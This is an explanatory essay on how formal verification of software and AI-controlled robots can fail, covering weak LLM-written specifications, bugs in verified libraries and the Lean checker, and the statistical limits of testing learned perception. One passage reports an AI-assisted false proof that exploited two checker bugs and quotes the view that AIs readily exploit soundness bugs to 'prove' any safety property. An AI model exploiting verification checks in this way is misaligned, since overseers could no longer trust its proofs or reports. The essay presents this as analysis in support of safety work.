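Another method introduces small faults into a correct program, for example by replacing < with ≤ or deleting a line, so nobody has to think of wrong outputs in advance. A good specification should make verification fail for each broken version. If a broken sorting program returns an empty list and still passes verification, the specification is too weak.

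Misu and colleagues describe a Java method that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters. A language model's specification required only that a lower-case letter become some upper-case letter, so "a" could become "Q". The specification also excluded valid inputs such as "+". Of 33 broken versions of the method, 36% failed verification against this specification. With an exact specification, 94% failed, and the other two "broken" versions behaved just like the original. With an empty specification, 9% still failed, because some failures don't depend on the specification.

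Such false detections are common. In a sample of 55 specifications, only 27% of the detections happened because the condition on the output ruled out the broken program's behaviour. Another 32% were timeouts, and the rest were other verification failures.

The method also depends on the original program being correct. Suppose the original sorting program wrongly drops duplicates, and the specification describes that behaviour exactly. Most further changes to the program will violate the specification, so the specification will get an excellent score. The method therefore misses the kind of error that Wang and colleagues found to be more common than weakness.

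To avoid false detections, Misu and colleagues altered the program's output, for example from 7 to 8, instead of the program itself, and counted a specification as rejecting the altered output only if the verifier proved that it did. They gave the scores as feedback to three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and VeriAct, the last of which they had built. On one set of 120 methods, the share of specifications that verified and met the 75% threshold rose from 60% to 75% for Codex, from 52% to 62% for Claude Code and from 57% to 63% for VeriAct, though the last gain could be due to chance. Claude Code's verification rate fell from 86% to 74%, partly because stronger specifications are harder to prove.

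### Translating back into ordinary language

Someone who can't read the formula can ask a second language model, which hasn't seen the original requirement, to translate the formula into English. For the robot's faulty formula, the translation might be "when the robot starts moving, the nearest person must be at least 1 m away". A safety officer could notice from the word "starts" that the formula only requires the distance at the moment the robot begins to move.

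Translating the specification back into English works less well when the translation is as vague as the original requirement. A model would probably translate the weak sorting formula as "the output is in ascending order", which is almost what the customer asked for. People who read that sentence assume that the output contains the same items as the input, but the formula doesn't require this. A translator may also trust a name such as "sorted" in the formula without checking how the specification defines it.

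*AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) applies a stricter version of the idea to specifications in ordinary language. A second AI agent rebuilds a piece of software from the specification alone, and tests and other AI agents compare the result with the original. In one example, the software had to distinguish between failing to read a record and failing to delete it. The developer's summary didn't mention this distinction, and the version rebuilt from it treated the two failures alike and scored 0.5 out of 6. A version rebuilt from a more exact, AI-written specification scored 6. On 72 real coding tasks, the AI-written specifications averaged 5.06 before revision and 5.74 after.

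Rebuilding the software from the specification exposes omissions that an agent can't fill by guessing, such as which error code to return. But an agent told to return a list "in ascending order" will almost certainly write a normal sorting program, because it knows what people mean by that, and its success would hide the specification's weakness. A specification that copies the original software's bugs also does well, because the original is the standard.

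One can also ask a language model directly whether a specification matches the requirement. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge 191 of its own specifications that had failed their tests, and it approved 49.

### Comparing independent drafts

Two models, or two people, can each formalise the same requirement, and a solver can search for a case where the formulas disagree. If one formula requires only that the output be in ascending order, and the other also requires it to have as many values as the input, the solver might find the input [3, 1] with an empty output. Somebody then has to decide whether an empty list is an acceptable answer, which is much easier than judging a page of logic.

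The solver can't determine which draft is right, even when one of them is an official reference. Nair and colleagues found a benchmark whose specification of a triangle's area was wrong because of a misplaced condition. It accepts an area of 999 for a triangle with base 2 and height 3, while the language model's version gave the correct area of 3.

Proving that two drafts agree can be difficult too. In another of their examples, one specification requires a program's result to be x + y, and the other requires the result minus x minus y to be 0. The automatic search failed to prove them equivalent. Such a failure doesn't mean the drafts differ, so an engineer who treats it as a warning will get many false alarms.

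As with the stop-sign networks, the solver can't find an error that both drafts share. For example, two language models may both measure "within 1 m of a person" from the robot's centre.

### Asking a person

All these methods eventually rely on someone who knows what the system should do, but people can disagree about whether a specification captures it. In Fan and colleagues' study, at least two of the researchers compared each contract with the behaviour it was meant to capture. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They disagreed more than 275 times about contracts written from English descriptions, which they attribute to the ambiguity of those descriptions. The two raters in Misu and colleagues' study agreed more closely on short Java methods, with a kappa of 0.75 for whether a specification was adequate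 overall.

These reviewers were specialists working on small programs. Most people who know a warehouse's safety rules can't read formal logic, and a specification for a whole warehouse would be far longer than one for a sorting function. Specialists can also write incomplete specifications themselves, as bugs found in verified programs have shown. The quality of review also matters for guaranteed safe AI, because some proposals would have AI systems write specifications for people to audit.

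One response is to make the formal language easier to read. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal query language that resembles English, for programs that set up and manage computers. The user confirms that the query expresses what they want, and a verifier called Astrogator checks AI-written code against the query. On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%.

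Those figures measure the step from query to code. The user still has to notice what the query leaves out. Councilman and colleagues give the example of a request to create a file at a certain location. The request doesn't specify the file's owner or contents, so a query that matches it exactly can allow programs the user would reject.

Amazon sells a service of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks, for written policies. A language model translates a document, such as a company's parental leave policy, into logical rules that the customer can inspect, edit and test. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, the service also translates the answer into logic, and a solver checks it against the rules. At the general release in August 2025, Amazon advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy".

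That figure describes how well the service judges answers, not the share of policy rules that the language model translates correctly, and "up to" makes it a best case. Suppose a policy grants leave to full-time employees after a year, but the translation leaves out "full-time". A chatbot tells a part-time employee that she qualifies. The solver can correctly prove that this answer follows from the translated rules, although the written policy denies her the leave.

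## Where have formally verified systems failed?

The sorting functions and contest programs in those studies were exercises. Engineers have also verified compilers and encryption libraries for real use, and people have found bugs in some of them. The bugs came from four places: the specification, the model of the environment, the unverified code around the verified part, and the checker.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested the code of three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several computers. People wrote the specifications for these systems, so the results are a useful baseline for specifications written by neural networks. The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim, a thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified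 program to the disk and the network. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered, although such protocols are notoriously hard to get right.

### Next to the verified code

One of the shim bugs was also a fault in the environment model. Chapar's guarantee relied on the network never delivering the same message twice. Its shim sent messages by UDP, an internet protocol that sometimes delivers duplicates, and a duplicate could make the data inconsistent. The engineers could have either made the shim discard duplicates or added duplicates to the model and redone the proof.

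Ten AI agents left a similar gap in 2026 when they built lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it in the proof assistant Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that never changed the data would satisfy that theorem too, but lean-zip's proofs also cover the steps of the compression method.

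kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The blogger stripped out the theorems and the documentation, so that nothing would give away the existence of the proofs, and handed the rest to a Claude agent. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that bombard software with altered inputs and watch for crashes, for about 19 hours. In more than 105 million runs it found two bugs, both outside the proofs.

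The first was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. An archive states the size of its contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) could crash the program. This part had no specification, and the agents had proved nothing about it. kirancodes.me compares the case to CompCert, a verified C compiler, where testers in 2011 found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes.

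The clean result for the rest of lean-zip may not be due to the theorems. The fuzzing mainly targeted memory errors, and Lean prevents most of those in any program, whether or not anyone has proved a theorem about it. The agent's assessment credited Lean's type system. To find out what the theorems added, someone would have to fuzz an unverified compression library written in Lean.

### Underneath the verified code

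The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that a compiled Lean program uses for jobs such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n. Computers usually hold such sums in 64 bits, which wrap around to zero at 2⁶⁴. If an archive lists n as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum should be 2⁶⁴ + 23 but comes out as 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes, and the program reads a much longer input into them, overwriting whatever comes next in memory.

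The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and the developers were already working on a fix when the blogger wrote about it. The theorems about lean-zip were still valid because they concern arrays as Lean's logic defines them, which always have room for their contents. The claim that the runtime provides such arrays is a premise, like Motion for the warehouse robot.

### Errors in a specification for encryption

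Fonseca and colleagues found their three specification bugs in research prototypes. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reports similar errors in libcrux, a formally verified encryption library developed by a commercial company, Cryspen. Part of libcrux implements ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key. ML-KEM is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers.

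ML-KEM saves space by compressing numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits each. To decompress a value y, a program multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A common way to round is to add half the divisor before dividing and then drop the remainder, which gives

(3,329 × y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ.

Compression divides by 3,329, so it first adds 1,664 to round to the nearest integer. Cryspen's specification also added 1,664 in decompression. With d = 1, decompression should map 0 and 1 to 0 and 1,665, but the specification maps them to 832 and 2,496.

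A second error was in the encryption formula, which added two polynomials in different representations without converting one of them first, so the sum was meaningless. Both errors had been in the specification since a Cryspen researcher committed the first version in August 2024.

The program itself did both calculations correctly, so a checker that compared it with the specification should have rejected the proof and exposed the errors. But Cryspen's build settings made the checker accept the relevant proofs without checking them. The third error that Symbolic Software reports also went unchecked for this reason. It is a lemma stating that a routine for reading 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4,095, returns only values that fit in one bit. Cryspen's documentation listed the module containing that lemma as fully verified.

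We know Cryspen's side of the dispute mainly from its critic's quotations. A week earlier, Symbolic Software had published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and two related libraries. Cryspen replied that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". It said one fault was in a fallback routine for certain processors and another was in an unverified wrapper, where the findings of Fonseca and colleagues suggest looking for bugs. Cryspen didn't mention a counter that could return to zero and make the encryption reuse numbers it must never repeat. It also replied before the three errors were public, so its reply doesn't address them.

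Symbolic Software sells security services and was plainly angry with Cryspen, but anyone can check the arithmetic. It overstates one point by claiming that the faulty decompression formula disagrees with the standard on every input. With d = 11, the formula agrees with the standard on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible values, including zero, and is wrong on the other 640.

Cryspen's statement about its verified code may be true in a narrow sense, since the program was correct and the checker had never verified these parts. That won't reassure a customer who took "verified" in the documentation to mean that a checker had accepted the proof.

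### When the checker accepts a false proof

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and Lean's proof checker, its kernel, accepted it. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The proof used no suspicious extra axioms, and Nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted it.

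Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a bug in the kernel. Lean users can define new types of object, and for certain complicated definitions the kernel skipped part of the check that every expression has the right type. This made it possible to write a proof that used an object of one type as if it had another, and so derive a contradiction. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used the bug to prove that 0 = 1, and warned that it could also be used to "prove" any safety property.

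The Lean developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report, according to their own account, which skybrian quotes on the forum Tildes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They released it the same day. Their release note, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), also explains why the second checker, Nanoda, didn't help. Nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar's proof exploited both. Someone else had independently reported the Nanoda bug, and its developers had only just fixed it.

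A second checker protects well against accidents, because an honest mistake is unlikely to trigger two unrelated bugs. It protects less well against a person or program that searches for bugs and can combine them. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more such cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs" (quoted by Brossard).

AI is also helping people find these bugs first. Six days before the Collatz release, the developers fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI. That bug was less serious than the Collatz bug, which got past Comparator, the tool that the developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), the earlier bug did not affect Comparator. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points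 out that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used a weakness closer to the runtime bug in lean-zip. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function that extracts part of a text. Its definition in Lean's logic returns an empty text when the requested position is extremely distant, but the compiled version returned the whole text. A proof could derive a contradiction by using the definition to show that the result was empty and the compiled version to show that it wasn't.

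The trick works only if the proof trusts the compiler's results, and it is not a kernel bug. Lean includes that trust as an extra axiom when a user lists the axioms a proof uses, so LLM2Cert's ban on extra axioms would block the trick. The Lean team merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

Checker bugs are the easiest of these failures to clean up after, even though one bug can undermine every proof in the system. Once developers fix the checker, users can rerun all their old proofs, and any that depended on the bug should fail. Users have no equivalent way to find every proof that depends on a wrong specification.

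### No crashes in 123 libraries

These failures contrast with a large success from October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification start-up, on the project. It took a few weeks, while proofs of this kind used to take experts years.

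The properties came from existing tests. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Each has one or more fuzz tests, short programs that feed an input to the library and report a failure if something goes wrong. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the verification project converted these tests into formal specifications automatically, and Claude then wrote the proofs. Claude didn't have to work out what the libraries' developers wanted, because whoever wrote each test had already decided which part of the library to run and what would count as a failure.

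EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for each of 239 fuzz tests and every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, too many for a person to read, but the kernel of the Rocq proof assistant checked them.

The claim holds if the processor is a RISC-V chip, Linux behaves as modelled, the program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, and all the library code it needs is in one file. EconoTimes doesn't report whether people or Claude wrote the model that sets these conditions.

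Most users don't meet the conditions. Anthropic acknowledges that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", two other processor families, and usually with a different version of the standard C library. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes this limitation and describes a project to extend such proofs to x86. The project has proved a theorem about a complete program from start to finish, including the standard library's long start-up routine. The theorem assumes one specific processor and a kernel that never refuses certain memory requests. It would still hold if the program crashed during start-up, before reaching the code its author wrote.

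Proofs about compiled code close one of the gaps in lean-zip. The executable also contains the code that allocates memory, so the proof would have to account for a bug like the one in Lean's runtime. The engineers no longer have to trust the compiler either, but they need an accurate model of the processor and the operating system.

"The program never crashes" is a modest property, since an image library that returned a blank picture for every file could satisfy it. But it is hard to specify incorrectly, because it means much the same thing for an image library as for a spreadsheet reader. The project included at least one proof of a more ambitious property, that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for the format. OpenNET doesn't report who translated that standard into logic, but whoever did could have made the same kind of mistake as Cryspen's researcher.

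Along the way, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. For the affected libraries, the proof covers the corrected code, so it applies to users only once they have installed the fixes.

The bugs are in some ways better evidence than the proofs, because a developer can confirm a crash by running the program on the input that causes it, regardless of the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make a similar point in *The proof is in the spec* about an Anthropic engineer who had Claude formalise one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs are real but don't think such a run establishes that the code is correct.

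### Human authors and machine authors

The wrong specifications in these cases appear to have come from people. Fonseca and colleagues found three, and Cryspen's library had two more. A handwritten specification therefore needs the Meaning premise as much as one from a language model does. The closest case to a machine's error is lean-zip's archive reader, which had no specification, but people also left unverified code around the proofs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar.

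Until recently, people wrote nearly all the specifications of verified systems, so nearly all the known errors are theirs. This doesn't mean that language models write safer specifications. When researchers measured generated specifications directly, they found high error rates. The methods that found the errors in these cases would also miss many of the errors that language models make. A fuzzer can detect a crash but not a theorem that is too weak, and Cryspen's errors were found because somebody with a grievance read the specification line by line.

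The cases also don't show how often verified systems fail. A blogger who fuzzes a verified program and finds nothing has less reason to write about it, and nobody has counted the verified programs in use. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three systems, but that number depends on how hard they looked. Their study is still the best evidence among these cases about where bugs occur, because they chose the systems first and then searched all the layers. The other cases are single incidents that became known because something had gone wrong.

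Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, suggests that who wrote a specification may matter less than how much review it received. CompCert and the seL4 kernel went through extensive peer review and other researchers built on them, yet people still found bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold. The number of people able to review a specification has surely not grown nearly as much. If a reviewed human specification is better than an unreviewed machine draft, the review could account for the entire difference. A fair comparison would give people and models the same requirements, allow the same time for review, and not tell the judges who wrote each specification.

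All of these systems are also ordinary software. Their inputs are bytes, and a programmer can write down exactly what counts as a memory error. None of their proofs depended on a network recognising a person behind a rack, so even a perfect record would be little evidence of how often the robot's Reading premise fails.

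## Can testing show that the learned part is right?

Nobody can prove that a camera network will notice every person near the robot, so the warehouse has to estimate how often the network fails. A short inequality connects that estimate to the proof:

P(harm) ≤ P(violation in the model) + P(a premise fails in deployment).

If harm occurs while every premise holds, the real run is one that the model allows, so the harm violates the specification in the model. Otherwise, at least one premise has failed. The probability of harm is therefore at most the probability of a violation in the model plus the probability that a premise fails. It can be lower than this sum because a premise can fail harmlessly, for example when the network overstates the distance to someone 40 m away.

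A formal proof bounds the first term, often at zero, but bounding the second requires evidence. Suppose that in an eight-hour shift Reading fails with probability 1 in 100 and Walking with probability 1 in 1,000, and that the other premises are certain. With a complete proof, the probability of harm is at most 1.1%. A weaker certificate that leaves a one-in-a-million chance of a violation raises that bound to 1.1001%. The engineers would lower the bound far more by improving the camera network than by improving the proof.

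Adding the probabilities doesn't require the failures to be independent. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same step for an agent that adopts a new plan only if its predicted advantage exceeds an allowance for errors in the world model. The allowance is too small with probability at most α, and the estimate of the advantage is too high with probability at most δ. The probability that the agent adopts a plan that brings no improvement is therefore at most α + δ.

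Some premises have no failure rate to measure. The premise Meaning is either true or false of the formula, and if it is false, it is false on every shift and for every robot that uses the formula. A probability for Meaning can only express the engineers' confidence, and no number of test pictures will change it.

### Ten thousand tests without an error

Suppose the engineers test the camera network on 10,000 independent pictures and find no errors. If the true error rate were 3 in 10,000, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.9997 to the power of 10,000, or about 5%. A higher error rate would make this result even less likely. Statisticians therefore give 3 in 10,000 as the upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence. For n tests without an error, the bound is about 3/n.

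The robot receives ten pictures a second, or 36,000 an hour. An error rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean about 11 errors an hour, and 10,000 correct answers in testing can't rule that out. The true number may be much lower, and many of the errors would happen when nobody is close to the robot.

It's also hard to make the tests independent. Ten thousand consecutive pictures are only about 17 minutes of film. Someone who stands in view for 20 seconds appears in 200 of them, and a network that recognises her in one will probably recognise her in the next. Counting each encounter with a person as one test, instead of each picture, gets closer to independence, but it makes 10,000 tests much harder to collect. Each test also needs a correct answer, so someone has to measure the real distance. If the engineers save time by taking the answers from a larger network, they will miss every error that the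 two networks share.

The same arithmetic applies to hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that errors occur less than once in 1,000 hours on average, the robot has to run for about 3,000 hours without an error. Ten robots could do that in under two weeks of continuous driving.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver intervening. They infer that the failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is fairly weak evidence, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of passing the test. A three-million-mile test would reduce that chance to 5%.

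### Errors add up over a task

A proof about a whole task usually needs the learned part to be right at every step. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for this case. Suppose that a proof shows the system to be safe for n steps in the world model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system is then safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ten steps a second, this gives:

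| Chance of a model error per step (ε) | Safe for 10,000 steps (17 minutes) | Safe for 288,000 steps (8 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | At least 37% | No useful bound |
| 1 in a million | At least 99% | At least 75% |
| 1 in 100 million | At least 99.99% | At least 99.7% |

By the 3/n rule, the engineers would need three million independent tests without an error to support the middle row.

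The formula assumes that the chance of an error at each step is at most ε, given that all the earlier steps were right. If ε is only the error rate for each step considered separately, the errors could be spread out so that every run of 10,000 steps contains exactly one. The guaranteed probability is then only 1 − nε, which is zero instead of 37% in the first row, and 71% instead of 75% for an eight-hour shift in the second row.

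These figures are lower bounds on safety. A model error often does no harm, so a robot with an ε of 1 in 10,000 may be much safer than its figure in the table. But the engineers would need other evidence to show that.

### A million years of testing

Aircraft software must meet much stricter requirements. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. If the system processes ten inputs a second, it may fail on no more than about 2.8 inputs in 10¹⁵.

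A system that only just meets this requirement fails about once every ten billion hours. Testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

Butler and Finelli also considered a shortcut in which engineers fix each bug as they find it and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

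The argument is about systems that process inputs quickly and have to be extremely reliable. If a system received one input a month and testers could try one every tenth of a second, testing would be expected to take 16 days. The warehouse robot is a fast system, but its owner might accept a risk well above one in a billion. Engineers can also replay recordings or run a simulator faster than real time, but they then need evidence that these resemble the warehouse.

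Engineers can avoid this problem for ordinary code by using a proof, but Reading has no formula to prove, so they have to rely on testing, despite its limits.

### How conformal prediction sets a margin

Conformal prediction doesn't remove those limits, but it makes good use of a modest number of tests. Engineers could use it to choose the camera network's error margin as follows:

1. They define a score for how wrong the network was in one encounter with a person. Here, the score is the largest amount by which it overstated the distance.
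2. They record, say, 99 encounters that played no part in training and calculate the score for each.
3. They choose an acceptable failure rate α, such as 10%.
4. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (99 + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up if necessary. Here it is the 90th. If that score is 0.22 m, the margin is 0.22 m.

There is then at least a 90% probability that the network will overstate the distance by no more than 0.22 m in the next encounter. This assumes that the new encounter is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that shuffling all 100 would not change the probabilities. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, and it can exceed the margin only if it takes one of the last ten.

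This reasoning does not depend on how the network works, and a bad network gets a larger margin. If the network misses a person altogether, the engineers can treat the score for that encounter as infinite. The margin would still be finite with nine such encounters among the 99, because the size of the nine largest scores does not affect it.

A stricter guarantee needs more data. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) includes the rule that the margin is infinite when there are too few calibration cases. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the engineers need at least 9,999 calibration encounters, and for one in a billion they need almost a billion. Butler and Finelli's argument therefore still applies to conformal prediction.

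The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. A set of 99 encounters might happen to contain few difficult ones and produce too small a margin. About one set in 20 would give a margin that holds in less than 85% of future encounters. Binny and Dixit therefore use a version of the guarantee that holds for most calibration sets.

The 90% promise is also an average over people. If one encounter in ten involves someone crouching, the margin could fail in all of those encounters and the promise would still be true.

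The method can also set the threshold of a detector. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) applies it to a learned classifier that judges whether a robot arm's next moves will spill a bottle. With this threshold, the arm accepts a spilling sequence with probability at most α if the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. A similar threshold could limit the share of people the camera network misses, though again only on average.

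*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) describes how to combine a conformal margin with a barrier function. The proof shows that the system stays in the safe region if the error of its motion model never exceeds r during a run. Calibration shows that the error exceeds r with probability at most α. The first term of the inequality is then zero and the second is at most α, so a run is safe with probability at least 1 − α. But this result holds only if the controller stays the same between calibration and deployment, and engineers usually calibrate r so that they can build it into a new controller.

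### When the controller changes the data

Suppose the engineers record their 99 encounters while the robot always stops 3 m from people. The new margin turns out to be small, so they let the robot drive closer. The cameras now have to judge shorter distances, with the robot's load hiding part of the person. People may also start to step out in front of the robot once they know it stops for them. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about their million-mile test, which could become misleading if other drivers grow more aggressive around self-driving cars.

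A system's actions help to determine which situations it meets next, and the resulting distribution of situations is called its closed-loop distribution. A new controller changes this distribution, so encounters recorded under the old one are no longer exchangeable with the new ones. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that recordings of pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car don't represent how people cross when the car accelerates. The problem is circular, because the margin determines how the car drives, the driving affects the pedestrians, and their behaviour determines the right margin.

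More recordings of the old controller don't solve this. Zhu and colleagues prove that even unlimited recordings may not be enough to determine whether a poor result came from the agent's world model or its decision-making. The model can be exactly right about every action the agent took and still be wrong about one it never tried. A planner that searches for such errors makes the problem worse.

In the 2026 paper, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct a small example in which calibration makes a safe system unsafe. The system has to stay on one side of a boundary. Positive commands move it toward the boundary and negative commands move it away, but the model predicts the reverse. During calibration the command is always −0.3, so the system moves away and every run is safe. The errors in these runs give a margin of about 1.34. To satisfy the barrier inequality with this margin, the filter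 issues positive commands of more than 0.8, which push the system across the boundary in every run. The model's error is then at least 2.5, far above the margin. A larger margin would not help, because the filter would issue even larger positive commands.

Few engineers would deploy a model that was wrong in this way, but the effect also appears in less contrived simulations. Binny and Dixit simulated three vehicles that predicted one another's movements and planned around them. They used conformal prediction to draw a region around each predicted position, with a target of at most 10% of actual positions outside it:

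| Method | Positions outside the region | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Calibrate once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrate after each change | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Retrain and recalibrate after each change | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

A single calibration missed its target by a factor of four, although it still prevented most collisions. The shift can also leave fewer positions outside the regions than the target allows. In a test with two vehicles and a target of 15%, only 0.3% fell outside after one calibration. The vehicles had become so cautious that some blocked each other and never reached their goals.

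To recalibrate, the engineers deploy the new controller, collect fresh data and calculate a new margin, repeating these steps until the margin settles. The guarantee applies to the settled system, but a margin can appear to settle and then start changing again, as it did with the three vehicles when Binny and Dixit kept recalibrating without retraining the predictor.

Before each new controller goes into use, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' method for barrier functions adds an allowance to the latest calibrated margin. The allowance is a limit on how much the change of controller could increase the model's error. They tested the method on a simulated robot in a maze with 17 obstacles, aiming for the margin to hold in 90% of runs. It held in 66.8% of runs after a single calibration, in 87.2% with repeated calibration and no allowance, and in 99.8% with the allowance. The robot stayed safe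 in every run under all three methods, so the allowance improved the guarantee but had no visible effect on safety in this maze.

The allowance adds a new premise, that we know how sensitive the error is to a change of controller. Engineers can sometimes derive a limit on this sensitivity from the equations of motion, though the limit grows exponentially with the length of the run. It is much harder to justify a limit on how people will react to a robot that drives differently.

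### Correcting the margin during deployment

Adaptive conformal inference does not assume exchangeability. Cao and Bansal use it in their filter for the slippery patch. If an error exceeds the current margin, the method aims for a larger margin at the next step, and otherwise it aims for a slightly smaller one. The average miss rate then approaches the target for any sequence of errors, including one an adversary has chosen.

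How fast the miss rate approaches its target depends on a step size. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05, the miss rate over 1,000 time steps is guaranteed to be within 1.9 percentage points of the target. For a robot running at ten time steps a second, that takes 100 seconds.

But the method can't guarantee when the misses occur. In an empty aisle, it may keep aiming for smaller margins because nothing goes wrong. After about 18 seconds without a miss, the settings in this example would allow more than 20 misses in a row before the method had to choose an infinite margin. Those misses would last over two seconds, while the robot can brake to a stop in half a second. If they began just as someone stepped into the aisle, the robot could hit that person even though the average miss rate stayed close to 10%.

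Engineers can also correct for a shift in advance by giving more weight to the calibration cases that will become more common under the new controller. As *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out, they need to know how the calibration and deployment distributions are related, which is hard to estimate when each case has many variables. In the warehouse, they would have to know how much more often people will step in front of the robot before deploying the new controller. Reweighting also can't help with situations that are missing from the calibration data.

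### Two networks that miss the same person

Adding a second network seems an easy way to get a very low error rate. If each of two networks misses 1 person in 1,000 and the misses are independent, a robot that brakes when either network detects someone will miss 1 person in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues mention multiplying error rates in this way for cars that detect objects with cameras, radar and laser scanners, provided the failures are independent.

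But some people, like the half-hidden stop sign, are hard for any network to detect. Suppose that 1 encounter in 100 is difficult, perhaps because a rack hides most of the person. Each network misses 1 in 10 of these people and nobody else, so it misses 1 in 1,000 overall. Even if the two networks' misses are unrelated within the difficult group, both miss 1 in 100 of those people. That is 1 in 10,000 overall, a hundred times the 1 in 1,000,000 that comes from multiplying the two overall rates. If both networks miss exactly the same people, adding the second one doesn't reduce the number missed.

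Software engineers have studied this problem for decades through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the versions decides each answer. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written programs on a million inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

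Language models show the same pattern. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the average share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. This was only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and the figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. Programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault.

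Buying networks from different companies helps only somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that AI companies train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same base models. It also cites Goel and colleagues' finding that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. If this holds for person detectors, better networks would each miss fewer people, but a second one would add less protection than its own error rate suggests.

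Voting can still be worthwhile. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports another study in which a majority vote among three AI-written programs reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. These results concern code, so we can't use them to estimate how strongly the errors of two person detectors are correlated, but they are a good reason for engineers to measure that correlation before multiplying any error rates.

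It is difficult to measure whether programs fail independently when failures are rare. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so two independent programs should fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, a 100-year test would probably still record no joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

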